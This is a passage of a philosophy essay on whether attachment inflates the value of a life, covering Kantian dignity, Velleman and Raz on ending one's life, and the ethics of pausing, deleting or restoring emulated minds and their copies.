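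David Enoch has suggested a reply for realists. If survival is at least somewhat good, then many of the beliefs that natural selection favoured because they help people survive will be roughly correct, even though they didn't spread because they were true. Critics object that this assumes what is in doubt. Enoch's defenders can reply that nobody could show that eyesight is reliable without trusting the senses at some point either. But even if his reply works, it won't reassure somebody who worries that people overvalue their lives, since people can value a somewhat good thing far too highly.

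### Can impartial concern escape?

A critic needs a more selective argument to cast doubt on the love of one's own survival without casting doubt on every other value. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer offered one in 2012. They began with a problem from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought it rational to pursue one's own good and also rational to pursue everyone's good impartially, but found no way to choose when the two conflict.

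De Lazari-Radek and Singer think an evolutionary explanation discredits partiality but not impartial concern. Natural selection easily explains why people put themselves and their families first. But it does not easily explain the conviction that one person's good matters no more than anyone else's, because parents who acted on it would have given strangers the food their own children needed. They propose that people reached this conviction by reasoning. The ability to reason evolved because it was useful, but it also lets people discover things that were no use to their ancestors, such as advanced mathematics.

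If they are right, people do overrate their own and their children's lives compared with other people's. An obvious example would be someone who would keep six months of life for himself rather than let a stranger have five years. But, as with the donations for the hungry girl in Mali, people could correct the imbalance by valuing strangers more. Singer, who has spent decades asking people to give more to the distant poor, would recommend this correction.

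Kahane replied in 2014 that the argument applies to more beliefs than de Lazari-Radek and Singer want. Impartial concern is concern for how well people's lives go, so it requires some idea of what is good and bad for them. Utilitarians like Singer believe that suffering is bad, but natural selection explains this belief at least as easily as it explains a mother's devotion, since creatures that didn't mind being burned would have died young. If the evolutionary explanation discredits her devotion, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, which leaves utilitarians with nothing to be impartially concerned about. If they can defend the belief in some other way, perhaps by saying that it is obvious on reflection, the mother can say it is just as obvious that she should put her son first.

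Utilitarians have a fairly good answer to part of this. Anyone who has had a kidney stone seems to know from the experience itself that pain is bad, without inferring it from how strongly she wants the pain to stop. Nobody can learn in this way that being dead is bad because, as Epicurus pointed out, there is no experience of being dead. So a critic might accept that pain is bad and still distrust the fear of death.

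However, this would not make death harmless. If we know from experience that pain is bad, we presumably also know from experience that pleasure is good, so even a hedonist who trusted only her own feelings would have a reason to want more good years.

The evolutionary argument most weakens a fear of death that is unconnected to what the coming years might hold. Ngo distinguishes fearing death from loving life, and says that his childhood fear was not closely linked to missing out on anything in particular. Suppose a very old man has finished everything he wanted to do, no longer enjoys his days, and is as frightened of dying as he was at 30. Evolution explains why he is still frightened, and he can't name anything that would justify the fear, so he shouldn't treat it as a sign that he has something to lose. He may still have something to lose, such as a visit from his granddaughter in the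 spring, but he would know about that from her letter, not from his fear.

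## Do persons have a worth that does not depend on anyone's feelings?

The granddaughter's letter gives the old man a reason to want to live longer, but most people would say that he matters whether or not she writes. On the view most opposed to the inflation claim, his worth stays the same however afraid he is and however little others care about him. Immanuel Kant gave this view its best-known form in 1785.

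### Price and dignity

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that everything with worth has either a price or a dignity. A thing has a price if something equivalent could replace it. It has a market price if it serves common human wants and needs, as skill and hard work do. It has an affective price, which some translators call a "fancy price", if it pleases people's taste without meeting any need, as wit and a lively imagination do. If a witty guest cancels, the hostess can invite someone else who is witty, so the guest's wit has a price, but the guest himself does not. Dignity is a worth above all price, with no equivalent. Kant ascribes it to morality, and to human beings insofar as they are capable of morality.

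Kant agrees with critics of attachment that the things people want have only conditional worth, because they would be worth nothing if nobody had the wants they satisfy. The beach snapshot is probably one of these things, since its worth depends on the granddaughter's tenderness. Kant does not think the worth of persons is conditional, so experiments showing that people prize mugs because of a feeling do not undermine his view of persons. He also thinks feelings are no use for measuring worth, because they differ endlessly in degree and one person's feeling cannot settle anything for somebody else, as the two fathers with drowning children found.

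Kant grounds dignity in rational agency. Persons can set their own aims and judge them by principles they could accept for everyone. He thinks each of us has to regard our own existence as an end in itself and not just as something useful. Everyone else does so on the same rational ground, so we must never treat anyone merely as a means. A man who gets a loan by falsely promising to repay it breaks this rule, because the lender could not agree to what the man is really doing.

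Kant calls the step from oneself to others a postulate, which he promises to support later in the book. He admits that he has so far shown only what people are committed to if they think morality is more than a fantasy. An error theorist, who thinks all moral claims are false, could accept everything up to this point.

### People who cannot reason

Newborns cannot set themselves aims or follow principles, and some people with severe cognitive impairments never will. In *Rethinking the Value of Humanity*, a review of recent essays on the subject, MacLean (2025) considers the reply that babies share in the worth of their species because humans can normally reason. He says defenders of this reply would have to explain why worth should pass, like a royal title, from those who have earned it to their relatives.

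Some Kantians answer that we cannot observe rational nature coming and going. Theunissen explains in *The Value of Humanity* that they hold we owe people respect whether or not their rational capacities are working well. This is sensible for a man who is drunk or asleep, but much less convincing for a woman who has never been able to reason. If no observation could count against her having a rational nature, it is hard to see why a dog could not have one too.

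Hill says in *Respect for Humanity* that infants and the mentally incompetent should not have all the rights and responsibilities of competent adults without qualification. That is clearly right about signing contracts, but it does not explain why nobody may use a baby merely as a means.

Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, makes a more radical change by arguing that all sentient beings are ends in themselves, in a somewhat different sense from Kant's. This would include mice, which Kant regarded as mere things, as well as a baby with an earache. A creature can therefore have this sort of worth without being a rational agent. I think that is a gain, but Kantians must still explain what, if anything, is special about persons.

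### Velleman's argument

Velleman (1999), in *A Right of Self-Termination?*, describes a dinner where a philosopher with a cigarette in his hand defended his right to live and die smoking. Velleman, a visiting speaker at the start of a year of chemotherapy, was outraged but said nothing. He first thought the man had forgotten how many relatives his cancer would also affect. Later he decided that his main objection was to the man's talking as if enough pleasure could compensate him for his own death.

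Velleman's argument against this attitude goes roughly as follows:

1. What is good for a person is what it makes sense to want for that person's sake.
2. So it is worth wanting only if the person is worth caring about.
3. The person's worth cannot consist in being good for somebody, because we would then have to ask whether that somebody mattered, and so on without end.
4. So persons have a worth that is not a benefit to anyone. Velleman identifies this with dignity.
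5. Benefits to a person matter only because the person does, so they cannot outweigh the person.
6. So nobody should trade a person for benefits to that person, even if the person is himself.

Velleman takes the first step from the philosopher Stephen Darwall and supports the second with an observation about self-hatred. A man who has done something shameful may stop caring whether his life goes well. He still knows that a holiday would be good for him, but he doesn't think he is worth it. In Velleman's words, "What's good for you wouldn't matter if you didn't matter."

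For the fifth step, Velleman compares a person to an end and the person's good to a means. In a later essay, he gives the example of people who make themselves miserable pursuing money. If money is worth having only for the sake of happiness, they are sacrificing the end for the means.

He concludes that it is wrong to end one's own life because it is no longer worth living, even if that judgment is correct. He compares it to selling oneself into slavery, which would be wrong at any price. But he doubts that this would entitle other people to intervene by force, and he takes no side on whether assisted suicide should be legal.

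The weak point is the fifth step. The first two steps seem just as true of a dog, since relief from pain is worth wanting for a dog's sake only if the dog matters. Yet a vet may put down a dog in agony because she cares about the dog, without thinking that its comfort matters more than the dog does. So the fact that one value depends on another does not show that it is always wrong to end a life for the sake of the one who lives it. Velleman needs a further reason why persons are different.

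### Autonomy and unbearable pain

Supporters of a right to die say people should be free to live and die by their own convictions about what makes life valuable. Velleman agrees that we should usually defer to people about what is good for them, even when they are mistaken. But he does not think we should defer to them about their dignity, which all persons share and which they are no better placed than anyone else to judge. It would also be inconsistent for someone to deny that he has any worth while asking us to follow his wishes out of respect for that worth.

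This is a good answer to somebody who denies having dignity, but a patient can ask for help to die without denying hers. She may think the decision is hers precisely because she is a rational agent. In *Beyond Price*, Velleman (2015) concedes that suicide may be an exercise of autonomy as well as an attack on it, and that respect was the wrong attitude to base his argument on.

He bases the new version on love, which he regards as another response to the worth of persons. He now says that a person's good is whatever it makes sense to want for her out of love, which is that she use her powers to pursue a variety of aims over time. He came to care about lacrosse and Morris dancing, for example, because his adolescent sons had taken them up. On this account, happiness is good for a person only because it is one of her aims. Someone who dies to escape unhappiness ends her pursuit of all her other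 aims, and so defeats the concern that made her happiness worth wanting.

But happiness seems to be good for people even when they have not adopted it as an aim. A baby with an earache has not adopted any aims, yet it would be good for her if the pain stopped. If relief can be good for someone in this way, a loving daughter can want her father to have more projects and also want an end to his pain. Near the end of his life she may not be able to have both, and Velleman's account of love does not show that she must always prefer the projects.

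Frances Kamm raised the case of a patient whose whole life has narrowed to unbearable pain. She thought that such a patient could "decline the honor of being a person". Velleman replies that dignity is not an honour, because an honour benefits whoever receives it. He agrees that death may be justified in Kamm's case, but because the pain has already destroyed the patient's ability to choose any aim except relief. He thinks respect can then require ending the patient's life, as when librarians destroy tattered books. He means dignity in Kant's sense rather than the everyday one, and points out that it does not depend on being able to walk unaided or control one's bowels.

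This explanation has some unwelcome results. A patient who can still think clearly has her dignity intact and so has no justification for dying, but by the time pain has destroyed her dignity, she is barely able to decide. Velleman accepts this, and says that, from the standpoint of love, her still being able to make the choice is a reason not to make it yet. That is harsh to tell someone who can see what the next month will be like. And if losing rational agency justifies death, it is unclear why the death of a contented woman with advanced dementia would not be justified too, and very few people would accept that it is. The obvious difference is that she is not in pain, so pain seems to matter more directly than Velleman allows.

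### Raz on respect for people

Raz argued that staying alive is good for people only if their lives have good contents. He sees that this creates a problem for the duty to respect life. If survival is not unconditionally good for someone, its value to him cannot explain why others must always respect his life. Murdering a lonely and miserable man is no less serious than murdering a cheerful one. In *Respecting people*, Raz (2001) says that the strength of the duty does not depend on how good the contents of a life are, though he allows that we may owe less respect to the life of a murderer.

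Raz's solution is that we must respect people rather than their lives. He distinguishes respecting something valuable, which everyone must do, from engaging with it, which is optional. A man who dislikes opera need not go, but he must not burn down the opera house. In the same way, a stranger need not befriend the miserable man but must not kill him. Raz adds that these duties rest on impersonal value and not on our attachments. This explains why the lifeguard has a duty to the friendless orphan.

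*Explaining the Value of Human Beings* (Theunissen, 2023) attributes to Raz an argument, much like Velleman's, that people have such value. It starts from the fact that a means is worth nothing if its end is worthless. Spreading false rumours about an election might help white nationalists, but that is no reason to do it, because the nationalists' cause has no value. Raz and Velleman extend the point to things that are good for people in themselves. Reading a novel may enrich a woman's life, but on their view this matters only if she has value, and her value cannot in turn consist in being good for something else.

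Raz disagrees with Velleman about ending one's own life, since he could see no mistake in a person choosing to die because of great, constant pain. This seems to me an advantage of Raz's view. He can say that nobody else may treat the miserable man's life as disposable, but he need not tell the man that he does himself an injustice by asking whether his life is worth continuing.

Kalderon (2006), in *Respecting Value*, reports that Raz considers his views Kantian in origin but also asks how people could be ends if an end is something we bring about by acting. In her earlier work, Theunissen answers that we also speak of acting for someone's sake. A woman who closes a meeting early for the sake of a tired colleague isn't trying to bring her colleague into existence.

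Theunissen nevertheless doubts that we need a worth that is good for nobody. She suggests that human beings are valuable because they can be good for themselves. Their aims give their lives a point and so make them able to live well, which is good for them. The chain of questions about who benefits would then end with the person. Since Theunissen thinks that what is good for people does not simply depend on their attitudes, a person's worth would still not depend on anybody's feelings. But Raz wanted to explain why the miserable man's worth stays the same when his chances of living well have gone, and her proposal makes that harder.

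### Hume's oyster

The most famous sceptical remark on the subject is Hume's claim in *Of Suicide* that a human life has "no greater importance to the universe than that of an oyster." He was attacking the religious doctrine that only God may decide when a life ends. If changing the course of nature were an offence against God, he argues, stepping out of the way of a falling stone would be just as wrong as suicide, because it lengthens a life beyond the time nature had set. Building a house or sailing a ship would also be wrong, since both alter nature. The Open University's teaching material on the essay treats the oyster remark as peripheral, and Hume says his conclusion would hold however important human life was.

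He compares dying to leaving a room and says that his death would matter more to him, but no more to the universe. This is close to the distinction between personal and impersonal value, and it looks like support for the inflation claim if people confuse the two.

But importance to the universe is a very odd standard. Nothing matters to the universe, including the torture of a child. If that showed that human lives have no special worth, it would also show that torture is not especially bad. Impersonal value does not require mattering to the universe. A lifeguard who thinks a stranger's life is worth a risk is not claiming that the universe is affected by whether the stranger lives.

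Hume also thought that "no man ever threw away life, while it was worth keeping", because our natural horror of death is too strong. If so, the fear of death would make people keep living too long, but no one would end their life too early. His own observation that people whose friends prevent a suicide seldom try again counts against this. He attributes it to a renewed horror of death, but we would also expect it if many of them had been wrong about whether their lives were worth keeping.

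### Is dignity a name for a feeling?

A more serious sceptical objection draws on Hume's account of morals, in which our concern for other people comes from sentiment. People are horrified at the thought of exchanging a child for money, as they were in the story of Johnny and the hospital budget. Philosophers then say that the child has a worth beyond all price. The sceptic suspects that this claim describes the horror without justifying it. Velleman admits that such talk sounds like religion, and calls it a secular version of the sanctity of human life. The problem about babies strengthens the suspicion, because we are much surer that babies matter than of any theory about why.

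A Kantian can point out that an official who dislikes a claimant still owes him an honest answer. If dignity were only a name for warm feelings, the official would have no such duty. This is a fair point, but Hume thought that we make allowances for our own position when we judge people. He could reply that the official may be relying on a general standard that comes from sentiment, even if he has no kind feelings today.

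Korsgaard answers differently, starting from what people do when they act for reasons. When your tooth hurts and you go to the dentist, you treat the fact that it is your tooth as reason enough. According to Korsgaard, to value a person just is to treat what matters to that person as worth pursuing, so you already value yourself, even if you feel no affection for yourself. She doesn't claim that we have discovered a precious property in human beings and ought to respond to it. If we had, it would be reasonable to ask, as MacLean does, why the property should be rationality and not the ability to fly.

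She developed this answer in reply to critics of her older argument, which Ridge examines in *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?* That argument held that our power of rational choice makes our aims good, and so must be good itself. The critics did not see why the source of something's goodness must also be good, since a bakery produces bread but is not edible. The new version avoids this problem because it no longer depends on a general rule that whatever gives things value must have value.

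The critics also asked why someone could not value his own humanity and nobody else's. Kant's reply is that other people value themselves on the same ground. If my pain is a good reason for me to act, it is hard to explain why yours is no reason at all. An egoist can answer that each person's pain is a reason only for that person to relieve it. This position is consistent, and Sidgwick found no argument that would persuade an egoist to give it up.

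Korsgaard's argument shows at most that people value themselves, not that they are right to. The football fan Rafael values a sport he thinks worthless, and a sceptic could likewise go to the dentist without believing that he himself has any worth. Korsgaard would reply that valuing comes before value, so there is no further fact for the sceptic to be right about. But someone who accepts this can no longer say that people value lives more than an independent fact warrants. They would need another standard, such as what people would value after reflection, and nobody has shown that reflection would make people care less about persons. The charge that dignity is only a name for a feeling is therefore most damaging to Velleman and Raz, who believe that love and respect are responses to a real worth. They can reply that without such worth we could not explain why anybody's good matters. This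 is a serious consideration but not a proof, because Theunissen may have another explanation.

### Does dignity make a longer life better?

Even if persons have dignity, it does not follow, on Kant's view, that we should keep them alive as long as possible, as we would guard a valuable painting. He says that a person is an end "only negatively", meaning one that we must never act against, not one that we should produce. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, goes further and argues that we should speak of the status of humanity, not its value. Velleman likewise denies that the worth of persons obliges us to have as many of them as possible, or always to keep the existing ones alive.

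Suppose a hospital could secretly kill a woman of eighty and give her bed to a man of thirty, who would otherwise die and who has fifty good years ahead of him. If we count only the contents of the two lives, the exchange looks worthwhile. If she has dignity, his fifty years are not an equivalent for her, and the hospital may not make the exchange even if nobody would miss her.

Suppose the same woman is deciding whether to have an operation that would give her six more months, most of them in bed. Her dignity is the same whether she lives to eighty or eighty and a half, so it does not make the extra time more valuable. She has to think about what the months would be like and who would visit. If her son urges her to have the operation because a human being is beyond price, he is right about his mother, but that does not give her a reason to want the six months.

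## What is lost when an emulated mind is ended and a copy remains?

Kant thought nothing could be equivalent to a person. An exact copy, with the same memories, character and plans, would be the closest thing to an equivalent that anyone could make. If people could copy minds, they would have to decide how much is lost when one copy ends and another continues, and whether the usual horror of death makes sense in that case.

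Nobody can copy a human mind yet. No method can yet record individual electrical pulses from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The report counts a program as an emulation only if it works through the same internal causes as the brain it copies. A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style well, but it would probably make up a memory if someone asked about one from her childhood that she had never written down. An emulation of her would have the memory or report that it was missing.

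In March 2026 the company Eon Systems used a map of a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons to drive a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), this fly cannot form memories because the connections in the model never change. The map therefore preserves everything lasting about the fly when it is switched off. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and scientists cited in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* think emulating one is probably a few decades away.

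An emulation would lose nothing by ending if it could not feel anything. The economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* describes a society of emulations, says he leaves aside whether they would be conscious. His colleague Bryan Caplan complained on Econlib (2016) that the book quietly treats them as just as human as you or me. Ending an emulation could be a death only if something like that is true, so this section assumes it is.

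### Five things an operator could do

Imagine a retired engineer called Nora had her brain scanned just before her body died. Her emulation lives in a pleasant virtual town and talks to her daughter every Sunday. The computer's operator could interrupt or end her in five ways. Some involve divergence, the growing difference between two copies of a mind as they have separate experiences.

| Act | What stops | What is lost for good |
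|---|---|---|
| Pausing Nora | Her experience, until someone restarts her | Nothing |
| Deleting one of two copies that run in step | One program, though perhaps no experience | No memories or plans |
| Deleting a copy that has diverged for an hour or a year | That copy's experience | Whatever she has learned and planned since the copies separated |
| Restoring an old backup in place of the running Nora | The running Nora's experience | Everything since the backup |
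| Deleting the only copy | All of Nora's experience | Everything |

A pause would be like a general anaesthetic, in that Nora would notice nothing between the operator stopping the program and restarting it. On the deprivation account of why death is bad, she loses one conversation with her daughter if the pause lasts a weekend, and she might lose all the conversations they had left if it lasts forty years.

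Pausing also involves some risk. If the operator has a 1 percent chance of losing the file each year, Nora's chance of waking up falls below half after 69 years. If nobody ever restarts her, she loses just as much as if he had deleted her on the first day. So Nora has good reason to fear a long pause, or one ordered by somebody she doesn't trust. If she dreaded a safe one-night pause as much as dying, she would be mistaken about what the pause does, not about how much her life is worth.

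### The glued computers

In a forum post about copied minds, one writer argued that killing a copy of an uploaded person is not murder. The argument begins with two copies that never diverge:

1. Put an identical computer next to the first, copy the program onto it, and run the two in step. They always receive the same inputs, so they always do the same thing.
2. Replace them with two flat machines made of gears and pulleys, which carry out the same computation more slowly. Press the machines together so that matching gears turn side by side.
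3. Glue each gear to its partner.
4. Instead of gluing two machines together, build one that is twice as thick.

The thick machine surely runs only one person. Gluing together parts that already move together doesn't seem to remove anybody, so the writer concludes that there was only one person all along. A participant in another thread, *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life*, similarly argued that running two identical uploads for a hundred years seems no better than running one for as long on a computer with transistors twice the size.

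But the argument also works in reverse. Someone who is sure that two separate computers run two people could conclude that the thick machine also runs two people. To decide which conclusion to accept, we have to ask whether any of the steps makes a real difference.

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) describes a similar series of steps in the opposite direction. He starts with one computer that runs a mind on copper wires. First he imagines a plane running lengthwise through each wire, which no current happens to cross. Then he replaces the plane with a thin sheet of insulation, and finally he moves the two halves of the computer far apart. Imagining a plane changes nothing, and neither does moving two halves that already work independently. So if there are two minds at the end, the second must have appeared with the insulation. Before that step, if something had blocked the upper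 half of a wire, the current would have flowed around it through the lower half, but the insulation prevents this.

Gluing the machines together makes the same difference in reverse. Before the gluing, someone could jam a gear in one machine and the other would keep running. Afterwards, jamming a gear also jams its partner in the other machine. The forum writer can reply that nobody jams any gears, and that a possibility that never happens can't affect how many people there are. But anyone who thinks a computer could have a mind probably has to care about such possibilities already. A film of the turning gears would show every movement the machine made, but it couldn't respond differently to different inputs.

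Bostrom also thinks that if the insulation leaked, so that signals sometimes crossed it at random, there could be more than one mind but fewer than two. He says a fraction of a pain would feel just like a whole one, and there would be less of it only in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do. This consequence of his view is hard to accept, but he argues that a single computer with unreliable parts raises the same puzzle, so people who reject his view of duplicates face it too.

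### Does a second brain add a second experience?

Bostrom uses "Duplication" for the view that two identical brains have two experiences, and "Unification" for the view that they share one. His main argument for Duplication is ethical. If Unification were true, torturing someone would add no pain to the world if an exact copy of the victim's brain was already in the same state elsewhere. The universe may well be infinite, and in that case every possible state of a human brain almost certainly occurs somewhere by chance. Under Unification, nobody could then cause or relieve any pain, because all possible experiences would exist whatever people did.

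In a message to an email list, Bruno (2008) called this "wishful thinking". He has a point, since a view can be awful for ethics and still be true. But Bostrom also points out that Unification has odd implications for brains. At 10:32 tonight your brain might enter a state that no other brain has ever been in and start adding experience to the world, then stop at 10:34 when it entered a more common one. Whether pricking your finger created a new pain would depend on what was happening in distant galaxies. This is hard to accept, though a supporter of Unification could do so without contradiction, because you would feel nothing unusual at 10:34.

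Even if Duplication is true, deleting one of two synchronised Noras may not kill anyone. Bostrom sets aside how many *people* there are, and allows that one person might have two identical experiences at once. The loss could still be large. Suppose Nora has ten good years ahead, worth 2 each. If the two copies share one experience, deleting one loses nothing. If they have separate experiences and the value adds up, their future is worth 40 and deleting one copy loses 20, as much as a stranger with the same prospects would lose by dying.

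Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About* proposes that if you can't tell from the inside which of two versions of your brain you are, both deserve equal moral weight. That seems right, but it doesn't determine how much the pair is worth, because two copies that each counted for half would also have equal weight.

### A billion Alices

In *Replication Ethics* (2017), the physicist Adrian Kent assumes that emulations are conscious and asks what repeating a life would add. In his thought experiment, Alice, Bob and some others are 21 and about to die of a disease that has left their brains intact. We can scan them before they die and let them live on as emulations, in worlds rich enough to make their lives worth living. We can either run Alice's life N times or run N different people's lives once each. Nobody outside will ever see these lives, and no copy of Alice knows about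 the others.

If each life has a value of V, both options are worth N × V, and the first takes fewer resources because it needs only one scan. So we should apparently save Alice over and over and let Bob die. Kent thinks many people will resist this because they believe that repeating Alice's life adds nothing ("replication futility") or adds less than a new person's life would ("replication inferiority").

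Kent finds it hard to escape the feeling that a billion identical Alices would be less good than a billion different people, but he has difficulty justifying it. An eleventh orange is worth less than the first because people get tired of oranges. Nobody will get tired of Alice's lives in this way, because nobody meets her and no copy of her remembers having lived before. Giving Alice N lives and Bob none might also be unjust, which is a good reason to save Bob. But this argument can't support replication futility, because it assumes that Alice benefits from the extra lives.

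A billion identical Alices in agony seem much worse than one, and hardly anyone would say that the operator has no reason to stop after the first. If repeated agony adds up, it is hard to see why repeated happiness shouldn't. People who are unimpressed by a billion happy Alices may be thinking about variety, which makes a universe more interesting to contemplate, but the lack of it doesn't make any Alice less happy.

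The claim that attachment inflates the value of a life is strongest when two copies run in step. Suppose the operator deletes one of two synchronised Noras, and a technician mourns her as he would a dead colleague. It is hard to see what he is mourning, because her memories, plans and friendships continue without a break, and her daughter can't tell which machine she talked to last Sunday. If Unification is true, he is grieving over nothing. If Duplication is true, there will be less happiness than there would have been, but that would also be true if the operator had decided not to start a third copy, and nobody would grieve over that.

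The technician might reasonably worry about losing a spare. If each machine independently has a 1 percent chance of failing this year, deleting one copy raises the chance that none survives from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. But a recent backup would protect against this almost as well.

Two Noras might be hard to keep identical. In the thread about multiple uploads, one participant listed small faults and delays that could make them diverge, and another replied that multiplayer games already solve this problem. Someone else asked whether correcting an error by overwriting one copy with the other would be a "death". The overwritten copy would have diverged for perhaps a thousandth of a second. Kent argues that if a second identical life adds nothing, a second life in which one spot of colour is briefly a different shade can add very little. By his reasoning, if exact duplicates don't matter, the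 loss of this slightly different copy hardly matters either.

### Forgetting a party

Hanson expects emulations to make many copies that diverge for longer than this. He uses the word "spur" for a short-lived copy made for one task and then ended or retired. For example, Nora might make a spur at noon to fill in her tax return while she has lunch. At one o'clock the spur hands over the completed form, and the operator deletes the spur.

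Hanson compares the end of a spur to going to a party after taking a drug that will stop you from remembering it. You might be sorry to forget the evening, but you wouldn't think you were going to die at the end of it. He suggests that emulations will see a spur's end the same way and ask whether they want to remember the task, not whether somebody is about to die.

The comparison is right about memory. In both cases, a woman the next day remembers everything up to a certain hour and nothing of the party or the tax return. But the woman who forgets the party has only one stream of thought, and it continues afterward. If she is in the middle of a sentence at midnight, she finishes it. She may wake up with sore feet and a vague dislike of the man who spilled wine on her, even if she can't remember why. The spur's stream of thought is separate from Nora's, and it stops while Nora's continues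 in another room.

The two cases would match only if the drug returned the woman's brain to exactly the state it was in before the party. That would require storing a complete record of that state and overwriting every change since. She would then be restored from a backup rather than having an ordinary lapse of memory, and it would be much less obvious that nobody had been lost. The comparison is reassuring partly because real drugs don't do this.

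At five to one, the spur might also ask why she should stop while the other Nora gets to have the afternoon. The woman at the party has no reason to ask this, because she will still be there the next day. A spur who only filled in a tax return might not need much of a mind, but many spurs would do skilled work that needed all of Nora's abilities, and they would presumably keep her curiosity and her wish to see her daughter.

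How much the spur loses depends on whether we look at her past or her future. The only part of her past that disappears with her is an hour of paperwork. But if she could otherwise have lived another forty years, the deprivation account seems to imply that she loses forty years, unless the other Nora's future makes up for it. Parfit's view that identity is not what matters suggests that it mostly does. The other Nora loves the same daughter and intends to finish the same memoir, so nearly everything the spur cares about will happen as she would wish. A mother who dies in the ordinary way leaves nobody like that behind. The end of an hour-old spur is therefore probably less bad than the mother's death, although the spur loses the chance to see any of that future herself.

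### What a year changes

Now suppose that the copy moves to another virtual town and lives there for a year. She learns Portuguese, takes up the cello and becomes close to a man called Tomás, whom she promises to help through his divorce. The Nora who stayed at home can't keep this promise because she has never heard of him. If the operator deletes the copy who moved away, Tomás loses his friend, and the remaining Nora's happy life doesn't bring her back. Like the person in Grau's example whose friend leaves for another planet, he has good reason to want the Nora he knows.

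Some people in the forum discussions have suggested that the loss depends on how much information a deleted copy contains that no other copy has. This gives plausible answers for synchronised copies and for the spur. But a year is less than 2 percent of a seventy-year life, and deleting the copy who moved away seems much worse than losing 2 percent of a person. The measure ignores what a person could go on to do, so it also gives odd results for ordinary people. Killing a man who had told his wife everything would be less wrong than killing a man with secrets, and killing a newborn baby would hardly matter.

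Kent recognizes that anyone who discounts duplicates needs a way to measure how different two lives are. He imagines telling an artificial intelligence to create as many valuable lives as possible, without counting exact repeats. It would probably find the life that took the fewest resources to run and fill the universe with tiny variations on it. Telling it to discount *nearly* identical lives too would require a definition of "nearly", which Kent doesn't offer. He also warns that people could misuse such a definition to claim that some group of living humans are all alike and therefore worth less.

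Those who believe in dignity face the opposite difficulty, because dignity doesn't grow by degrees. If the copy is already a separate person at five past twelve, deleting her then to free up an hour of computing time is as wrong as deleting her a year later. If she isn't yet a separate person, a Kantian needs to say when she becomes one, and nothing in her gradual divergence seems to mark the moment.

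### Going back to a backup

Suppose Nora's computer fails in December and the latest backup is from January. Restoring the backup is a rescue, because otherwise there would be no Nora at all. But if the operator replaces a working December Nora with the January backup, he does the same thing he did when he deleted the copy who had moved away. He ends a Nora who has diverged for a year and keeps another who was paused during that time. If it is wrong to delete the copy who moved away, it is hard to see how this could be acceptable.

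Replacing Nora, an emulated mind, with an earlier backup may look more innocent than deleting her outright, because a woman called Nora is still living in the same house the next morning. That could tempt the operator to do it. If Nora works for him and decided in March to leave, he could restore her January backup and get a contented employee who doesn't know she ever wanted to go. She can't complain about what he did, but he has still undone a decision that was hers to make.

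In ordinary life, the closest comparison to restoring a mind from a backup is a head injury that erases a year of memories. Families don't hold funerals for people with such injuries, which suggests that restoring a backup isn't quite a death. But these patients often keep skills and habits from the missing year, whereas a restored Nora would keep nothing from the time after her backup.

The inflation claim would be right about Nora's friends if they went into mourning because she lost ten minutes in this way, but wrong about a man who met her in February, married her in the summer and is heartbroken when the operator restores her to her January state. The restored Nora has never met him. He might win her over again, but he would be starting from the beginning, and she might prefer somebody else.

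### Would a child accept the copy?

The technician who mourned a synchronised copy may simply have felt that the deleted Nora was special and the other was a substitute. The psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom found a similar feeling in young children in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*. They used a conjuring trick to convince children that a machine could copy any object exactly. The children were less willing to accept a copy of an attachment object, such as a toy they slept with every night, than a copy of another favourite toy.

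The University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* adds that a quarter of the children refused to let the machine copy their special object, and that most of those who agreed wanted the original back. They didn't mind which one they got with other toys, so they can't just have been afraid that the machine made bad copies. In another experiment, the researchers told some six-year-olds that a metal goblet was special because it had belonged to the Queen, and others that it was made of precious metal. Children often valued an object more than its copy if the Queen had owned it, but not if it was valuable for other reasons.

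A child who wants her own blanket back instead of a copy is not necessarily making a mistake. She has slept with the original for years, which is a real difference between the two, and the copy has no feelings to hurt. A copy of a mind does not differ from its original in this way, and it has feelings that can be hurt.

When the operator copies Nora's program, both copies begin with the same seventy years of memories from the same woman. One may run on the older machine, but that has nothing to do with anything Nora did or felt. Either copy would do for her daughter, and it would be strange for her to prefer one because of the machine it runs on.

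Children seem to doubt that a copied mind would be complete. *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind* reports experiments by Hood, Bloom and Nathalia Gjersoe in which five- and six-year-olds saw a machine apparently duplicate a live hamster. The children thought the second hamster had more of the first one's physical features than of its memories, and they credited it with even fewer memories if the first hamster had a name. Anyone who rejected a copy of Nora because they thought it lacked some of her memories would be wrong, since a successful emulation would have them all.

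The copies may differ in ways nobody knows about yet. Kent compares personal identity to fatherhood. In earlier centuries, if a woman had several partners, people might have said that her child's father was simply the man who accepted the role. The discovery of DNA revealed a further fact, which many people care about deeply. A future science of consciousness might similarly reveal that only one of two copies continues the original person. This is only a possibility for now, so it gives Nora's daughter little reason to favour one copy.

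Even if she had a reason to favour one copy, it would be a reason to spend her Sundays with that copy, and the other would still have a life to lose. The child's preference harms nobody because a blanket has no feelings, but a rejected Nora might mind very much about being discarded. In this case attachment could make people value a life too little, since someone devoted to the original may find it easy to dismiss the copy as an imitation.

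### The only copy

In *Value of a Computational Process* (2012), the blogger Jeff Kaufman imagines an emulated person who cuts off all contact with the world and is very happy alone. Somebody then proposes switching the emulation off and reusing the hardware, since nobody would know. Kaufman thinks this would be wrong. As with the friendless orphan, the value of this person's life can't come from anyone else's attachment.

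The inflation claim is weakest when the only copy is deleted. Nobody is left to carry out the hermit's plans or remember his life from the inside, so the arguments that made the end of a spur seem less serious don't apply. Even people who measure the loss by unique information would agree that everything is gone. The philosopher Harris, in *The “Life” of the Mind*, argues that persons deserve equal concern whether or not they are biologically alive, and calls death a loss for which its victim can never be compensated.

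The only remaining reasons to think the loss is exaggerated apply to any human death, such as doubt about whether being alive is good in itself, and they are no stronger when the victim runs on a computer. The loss may even be greater than people are used to. The woman who died at 40 lost years worth 90 in total, but an emulation who could have had a thousand more years worth 2 each would lose 2,000. A fear of death suited to human lifespans might be too weak for a loss that large.

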